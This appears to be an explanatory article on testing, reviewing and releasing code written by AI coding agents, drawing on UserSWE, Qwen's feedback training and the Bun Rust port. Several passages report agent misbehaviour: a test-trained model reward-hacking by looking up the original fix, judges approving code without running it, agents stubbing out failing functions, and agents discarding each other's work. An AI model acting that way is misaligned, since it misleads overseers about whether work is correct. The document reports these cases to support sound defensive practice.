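A developer who works with an agent for an hour can correct a misunderstanding, whereas a single vote can only record it. Most benchmarks don't measure how well an agent uses such corrections, because they provide one complete request and grade one answer. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) tested 11 agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks in which a simulated developer responds to each attempt.

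To be realistic, the simulated developer imitates patterns found in 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Of the 13,530 sessions that changed code, 53% opened with a clear description of the problem and no theory about its cause, such as "parse_date crashes on European dates". Only 19% opened with a clear description and the right cause. Among sessions with at least five turns on one issue, under 3% stayed clear and correct throughout. The simulated developer is therefore sometimes vague and sometimes blames the wrong part of the program.

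One language model writes the developer's messages and judges the agent's work, mainly by tests that run after every turn. A second model, from a different company, can rewrite these decisions before they take effect. It rewrote 40.9% of them, mostly for reasons serious enough to affect the score or the next request. A single AI judge would therefore have been unreliable for this benchmark.

The share of tasks resolved within a given number of turns was:

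| Agent's model | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 56.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 led after the first turn, but GPT-6 Astra had overtaken it by the fourth. At the end, Astra had resolved 59 tasks, just one more than either Opus 5 or Grok 4.6. First-turn scores are low partly by design, because 22 of the tasks contain a second bug that the developer mentions only later.

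UserSWE also rewards agents for needing fewer corrections. With a limit of *K* turns, a task that takes *k* turns earns

(*K* + 1 − *k*) / *K*,

and an unfinished task earns nothing. With a limit of five turns, a fix on the second turn earns 0.8 and a fix on the fifth earns 0.2. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half, so asking a question costs less than a failed attempt. Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.640, and Astra came fourth with 0.561.

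The way people phrase feedback also affects the results. On 50 of the tasks, Wu, Luo and colleagues compared the realistic developer with an ideal one who was always clear and right about the cause. Astra scored 0.656 with the ideal developer and 0.580 with the realistic one, while Opus 5 scored 0.688 and 0.668. Kimi K3 did slightly better with the realistic developer, but with so few tasks the difference may be due to chance.

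The simulated developer has a large advantage over a real one because it uses the test results to choose its next complaint. If a test covers 3 April, the simulated developer can bring up that case, while a real developer may hear about it only when a customer complains. UserSWE therefore measures how well agents use corrections, but it can't show how often people would notice the faults and give those corrections.

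### Training on real complaints

The Qwen team collected feedback from 125,528 records of senior engineers at its company using a coding assistant for real work. A language model labelled each reply from an engineer as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous response. The model had to quote the words that supported each label and choose neutral when in doubt.

Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied engineers mostly moved on to the next request without comment. If a patch that guesses at the cause stops a crash and the engineer moves on, it gets the same neutral label as a sound fix. The complaints are more informative, with 56.6% about faulty execution and 21.1% about misunderstood requests.

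The simplest way to train on these records is to have the model imitate the assistant's responses and give less weight to those that drew complaints. Leaving out the disliked responses lowered the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because a response with one fault still contains a lot of sound work. Reducing their weight by a fifth raised the average to 44.4%, but halving it lowered the average to 35.1%, worse than leaving them out, so this method is at best hard to tune.

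The team got better results with Span-KTO, which trains directly on likes and dislikes without a reward model. For each response, let *r* be the logarithm of how much more likely the model now is to write it than a frozen copy from before the training. Let *z* be a running average of *r* over recent responses, and let σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which rises from 0 to 1. Apart from constant weights, training tries to increase

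- σ(*β*(*r* − *z*)) for responses that users liked, and
- σ(−*β*(*r* − *z*)) for responses that they disliked.

The constant *β* sets how strongly the labels affect training. Training makes the model more likely to write the liked responses and less likely to write the disliked ones, but this effect weakens once a response is far from the average. The model learns to imitate the neutral responses.

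With Span-KTO, the model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% when it imitated all responses equally. On a private company benchmark, its score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The improvement on tests suggests that the engineers' complaints contained information about correctness. An AI judge also found that, on tasks the model still failed, it wasted less effort and explained problems more clearly.

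These users were experienced engineers working on their own company's code, so they could notice mistakes and had a reason to mention them. Complaints from beginners might be less useful. The team compared the best saved version of the model from each training method, which tends to raise all the scores a little.

### The limits of each reward source

The Qwen team argues that a good reward must be practical to use at the scale of training, reflect what the user wants, and stay accurate as the model gets better at earning it. In the team's view, every current source of reward lacks at least one of these qualities. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges are also practical and cover more, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert review covers what matters and is hard to fool, but experts can't review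 millions of attempts. The results from evaluators who had ten minutes per program suggest that even expert review is hard to fool only when the experts have enough time.

The team's own experiment with test rewards shows how misleading a pass rate alone can be. It trained one model on test results alone and another with a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix. Averaged over three SWE-bench benchmarks, the first model passed 68.8% of tasks and the second 61.1%. But the monitor flagged more than two-fifths of the first model's passes and almost none of the second's. When only unflagged passes were counted, the second model led by 60.5% to 40.2%. That comparison probably overstates the second model's lead, because the same monitor supplied the penalties and counted the cheating, so any trick it missed counted as honest work.

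The team used an AI agent to judge whole programs built from a written description. The judge compared up to four versions of a program and, 67.4% of the time, picked the one that did best on the original project's tests. Early versions of the judge approved code without running it, or repaired the program before grading it. More detailed instructions improved the judge's accuracy up to a point, but the longest set lowered it to 59.6%.

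Training on 9,139 examples that this kind of judge had approved gave a score of 23.5 on new tasks, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 examples, with no judge, gave a slightly higher score of 24.8 but required more computation.

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks. Its experiments show that several rewards failed in one company's training, but not that every fixed reward must fail. The advice doesn't depend on the broader claim, because a developer who regularly checks for new tricks loses little if there are none.

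### Where people judge code well

How far to rely on human feedback depends on what the person has to notice:

| What people judge | How well feedback works | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Well | The person who made the request knows what she meant. Misunderstandings caused 21.1% of the complaints that the Qwen team recorded. |
| User interface | Well, if the program runs | People can see and try the result, as in the arena that Zhuo and colleagues built, though some voters put looks before function. |
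| Naming | Well | A test can't decide whether a name is clear, but the people who will read the code can. |
| Fit with a project | Fairly well | Maintainers know their conventions and refuse working patches that ignore them, though their verdicts vary. |
| Rare inputs | Poorly | The evaluators whom Wen and colleagues studied wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program. |
| Concurrency (several operations at once) | Poorly | Two customers might get the same invoice number only if they order at the same instant, which one person trying the program won't see. |
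| Security | Poorly | As with the invoice page, a flaw may not show in ordinary use. |
| Large patches | Poorly | Many developers in the survey of agent users had difficulty reviewing them, and one verdict on a whole patch doesn't identify the faulty part. |

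## Choosing tests and review for a software task

No team can afford every kind of test and review for every patch an agent writes. Two questions about a task help a developer decide which checks are worth their cost:

1. How completely can a machine check the right behaviour?
2. How much would a mistake cost, and could anyone undo it?

Whether a program can check an agent's work depends on the test oracle, the means of deciding if an output is correct. When an agent reorganises code without changing what it does, the old code gives the expected output for any input. When the request is for a clearer invoice page, no program can check whether customers find it clearer. The choice of tests and review also depends on what harm would remain after the team reverted the patch. Reverting a new colour scheme undoes everything, but reverting a patch that misreads dates doesn't correct the invoices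 that customers have already received.

| Task | How far a machine can check it | Cost of a mistake, and whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Partly. A test can reproduce the reported fault, but the report may leave out other cases. | Usually low, unless the code has written wrong data. |
| New feature | Partly. Tests cover only what somebody has specified. | Low at first, higher once other code depends on it. |
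| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | Largely. The old code supplies the answers. | Usually low, and easy to revert. |
| Port to another language | Largely. The old program supplies the answers. | High, because everything changes at once. The team can go back while it keeps the old version. |
| User interface | Function partly, clarity and looks hardly at all. | Usually low, and easy to revert. |
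| Access-control change | Poorly, until somebody writes down who may do what. | High. Nobody can take back data that a stranger has read. |
| Database or infrastructure change | Partly, by rehearsing it on a copy. | High. Deleted data comes back only from a backup. |

If tests can settle the matter and a mistake is cheap, a patch may need no human reader. If tests can't settle it but a mistake is cheap, the team can release the change to a few customers and watch. Costly mistakes justify more testing where good tests exist, and a careful human reader where they don't. Applied to the seven tasks, this gives:

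| Task | Suitable tests | Reviewer | Look first at | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | A test that reproduces the report, plus the existing suite | An AI reviewer, then someone who knows the users | Whether the cause is gone or only the symptom | Edits to existing tests |
| New feature | Tests written from the requirements | The person who asked for it and a maintainer | Missing requirements, duplicated code | New packages |
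| Refactoring | The unchanged suite, and old and new code on the same inputs | An AI reviewer, with a person reading samples | Any change in behaviour | Edits to existing tests |
| Port | The old program's suite, direct comparison, fuzzing | AI reviewers for every file, and an engineer who knows both languages | Code that looks the same but works differently | Skipping a test, public release, deleting the old version |
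| User interface | Automated clicks through the main tasks | Someone who uses the running page | The main task, with realistic data | Release to all customers |
| Access control | Handwritten tests of what the program must refuse | A maintainer with security experience | Every route to the data, including unchanged ones | Any change to permissions or security tests |
| Database or infrastructure | A rehearsal on a copy, and a trial restore from backup | Whoever runs the live system | What the change deletes, and how to undo it | Every command on the live system |

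These starting points follow from the two questions, and a team should adjust them to its own product. The developer should choose the row based on the files the patch changes as well as the request, because the request alone can be misleading. "Fix the crash on European dates" is a bug fix, but if the agent also edits a deployment script, the patch needs the checks for an infrastructure change. OWASP recommends automatic CI checks that flag changes to tests, CI settings, lockfiles (which record the exact version of each package) and any file outside the requested scope.

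### A port: Bun from Zig to Rust

A port only has to give the same answers as the old program, so the old program can supply the expected output for every input, even if nobody wrote down what it should do. This makes the shop's logs good material for testing a port, though they were little use for checking the bug fix because they don't include the correct answers.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail how agents ported Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Claude Code is built on it. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

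In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude working at once got the port ready to merge in 11 days. The port added about a million lines, which would take one person about 2,000 hours to read at 500 lines an hour, or roughly a working year. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original himself and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies.

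Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite, whose 60,624 tests on Linux made almost 1.4 million comparisons with expected results. The suite is in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without translation. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to rewrite them too, and could have made the same mistake in both the code and its test. Sumner merged the port once the whole suite had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running.

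When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the agents stopped using stand-ins within hours. Agents sharing one copy of the repository also ran commands that could discard each other's unfinished work, so he banned those commands in their instructions. Instructions weren't enough for tests that could use up the machine's memory, so he had the operating system enforce limits.

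The suite also failed the Rust port for an improvement. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested levels and required an error, which the old version returned because it ran out of working memory. The Rust port used less memory and read the file successfully.

### What went wrong in the port

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, faults that the port had introduced, and he reported that all 19 were fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One of them, simplified, was this:

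```
assert(add_file(f) == expected);          // Zig: add_file always runs
debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected);   // Rust: release builds omit it
```

The code worked in the debug build, which developers use while they work. In the release build, which customers get, Rust removed the whole check, including the call that added the file, and in some projects this broke a feature that updates web pages during development. The line looks almost the same in the original and the port, so the reviewer of a port needs a list of constructs that change meaning between the languages. The team should also run its tests on the release build.

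In another case, a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, which triggered an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, and Bun crashed. Comparing a port with the original program doesn't reveal the original's own bugs. If an agent ported the guessing date parser, a version that correctly read 3 April would fail the comparison.

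The port also fixed bugs. Sumner counts 128 that occur in the last Zig version but not in the new one. Prisma, a company that runs applications on Bun, describes a test that ran the same script on both versions. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the old version, but peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds on the new one.

Sumner's employer sells the model that did the work, and his count of 19 covers only the faults people had found before the first stable release. The notes for a September update, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list 202 fixed issues, but the update also includes new features and general improvements, so 202 isn't a count of the port's faults either. Sumner's account is good evidence that agents can port a large program that already has an extensive, language-independent test suite. A team without one would first have to build one, perhaps by recording what the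 old program does with a year of real inputs.

### An access-control change

Suppose the developer asks her agent to let accountants see the invoices of the shops they work for, and it writes this:

```
def can_view(user, invoice):
    if user.role == "accountant":
        return True
    return user.id == invoice.customer_id
```

The agent adds three tests, in which an accountant opens a client's invoice, a customer opens her own invoice, and a second customer tries to open the first customer's invoice and is refused. All three pass, and together they run every line of the function. But an accountant can now read the invoices of every shop in the system, because the function doesn't check which shops she works for.

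Tests of a feature mostly confirm that permitted users have access. Security also depends on the program refusing everyone else, and there are usually many more cases to refuse. A program with 5 kinds of user, 40 pages and 4 actions on each page has 800 combinations. If 120 of them are permitted, a suite that tests only those 120 provides no evidence about the other 680, even if every test passes. The 800 combinations also don't account for whose records are being opened, such as whether an invoice belongs to an accountant's client or to a stranger. Ordinary use won't reveal missing refusals either, because few accountants try to open the books of a business that isn't their client.

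The developer can improve the tests by listing what each user is allowed to do. A short program can then try every combination of user and action, including an accountant opening a stranger's invoice, and check that the software refuses anything the list doesn't permit. This automates most of the checking, but a person still has to make sure the list is right. If the agent writes the list from its own code, the list will repeat any permission mistakes in that code, and the tests will pass anyway.

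The US standards institute, NIST, publishes general guidance on secure development. A draft revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), recommends testing how security features behave when access should be refused, and assessing risk more rigorously for access control than for ordinary code. OWASP advises developers to write the tests for logins and permissions by hand and to add cases the agent missed, such as an expired login. Both are expert advice, and neither includes measurements of how many flaws it prevents. Models handled access control poorly on LSCBench, which supports the concern behind the advice.

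The reviewer should start with the other ways to reach an invoice, such as search results, PDF links and monthly exports. The patch may restrict access to the invoice page but not to the exports, and a reviewer who reads only the changed lines will not see the exports.

### How much several checks catch together

Most of the tasks in the table call for more than one check. Suppose 100 defective changes arrive. The tests miss 40% of them, an AI reviewer misses 50%, and a person misses 60%. If the misses are independent, the number that gets through all three is

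100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12.

But defects that the tests miss may be hard for the AI reviewer too, for instance because both depend on the same incomplete request. Suppose the reviewer misses 90% of the defects that got past the tests, while the person still misses 60% of whatever reaches her:

| Defects remaining | After the tests | After the AI reviewer | After the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 40 | 20 | 12 |
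| AI reviewer misses 90% of what the tests missed | 40 | 36 | about 22 |

The AI reviewer could have the same overall score in both rows. If, out of every 100 defects, it catches 46 of the 60 that the tests catch and 4 of the 40 that they miss, it still catches 50. A team that measured it on all defective changes would see a miss rate of 50% and expect 12 defects to get through, but 22 would. The useful figure is the reviewer's miss rate on changes that have already passed the tests.

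In the study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted between 45% and 67% of the wrong patches that had passed the tests. At those rates, roughly 18 to 27 of the 40 defects here would remain, which is much closer to the first row than the second.

The person's review helps more when the AI reviewer misses the same defects as the tests: she catches 14 defects in the second row and 8 in the first. This assumes she notices different things from the tests and the AI reviewer, so she should spend her time on what they can't check, such as what the customers meant.

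Every added check also delays some sound changes. If three checks each independently delay 10% of sound changes, only 73% (0.9³) avoid delay. If a team adds a check after every incident, people may start working around the checks.

### Procedures before the merge

**Small patches.** A developer can ask an agent to split a large change into small patches, each with its own purpose. Findings by Kraishan and by Wu and colleagues suggest that people review smaller patches sooner and follow them more easily, but they don't suggest that splitting a patch lets fewer defects through. Splitting can also create extra work. Sumner ported Bun all at once because converting it piece by piece would have required temporary code to connect the two languages.

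A person who writes the test for 3 April before the agent starts has to decide the right answer without being influenced by the patch. A second agent that sees only the request is a cheaper substitute, though it may misread the request in the same way. OWASP advises against letting one agent write both security-critical code and its tests without an independent check. That advice is a practitioner's judgement, but it fits the evidence that agents will write code to suit a test they can see.

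**Protected test files.** The support here is stronger, because Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests stopped agents from editing them without harming ordinary work. Where an agent does need to change tests, OWASP lists what a person should look for:

- tests that the agent has deleted;
- weaker comparisons, such as a test that used to require 3 April and now accepts any date;
- stand-ins that replace the very part of the program the test was meant to exercise;
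- tests that record whatever the new code does as the right answer.

CI can flag deleted tests and a fall in the number of comparisons automatically. It can't tell if a new expected answer is right.

**A named human owner.** OWASP wants a named person to be responsible for each change AI writes, and a record of who approved it and which model wrote it. Booth and colleagues give the example of a project whose designated owner approves every change others make. Code-hosting sites can enforce this with a file that lists who must approve changes to each part of a project. For the invoicing program, changes to date handling could require approval from the colleague who looks after the Spanish accounts.

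OWASP says that an approval should mean the developer has reviewed and understood the change. Nobody could review and understand the Bun port's million lines in 11 days. Sumner was clearly its owner, but he understood only the process, the tests and part of the code. That may be enough for a port with a strong oracle, but it would be a poor basis for approving an access-control change, where passing tests are much weaker evidence.

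### Release and rollback

Some defects will get through every check, so how a team releases a change also matters. In a staged release, a small group of customers gets the change first. Programmers call this early version a canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas.

Suppose a program has 100,000 customers and a change introduces a fault that affects one in 1,000 of them. If a random 1% get the change first, the chance that the fault affects at least one of those 1,000 people is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. On average, the first stage harms one customer, whereas a full release would harm 100. But the team learns of the fault only if an affected customer reports it or an automatic check detects it.

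If the first customers to receive a change to date handling are all American, none of them will type 31/12/2025, and the date parser will seem to work even if it can't handle that format. The first group should include Spanish shops, and someone should compare the new invoices with the customers' orders without waiting for complaints.

The Bun team released its port in stages. It merged the Rust code on 14 May, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June, before the first stable release. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, supports this account: he found the number of an unreleased Bun version in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the change. Claude Code is a demanding test, but it is a single program and probably leaves many of Bun's features unused, so a month with few noticeable problems there is weaker evidence that the port works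 for Bun's other users.

Booth and colleagues recommend staged releases that allow time for customers' reports, and automatic rollback to the last working configuration when an update fails. The update system should block unauthorized rollbacks to versions with known security holes. This advice is new since version 1.1, from February 2022, and appears in a draft on which NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. The framework is based on established practice and its examples are options for teams to adapt, so its official standing doesn't show how well any one procedure works on agents' code.

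Rollback restores the old program, but it doesn't undo the effects the new one has already had. It can't reverse the disclosure if an accountant has seen another shop's invoices, and it can't recover deleted data alone. Suppose an agent converts the shop's dates from text into a proper date format and deletes the original text in the same change. If it has misread the Spanish dates, going back to the old program won't bring back what the customers typed. The developer can avoid this by having the agent store the new dates beside the old text, comparing the two for a few weeks, and treating the deletion as a separate change. Before she approves the deletion, she should restore a backup onto a spare machine to make sure it works.
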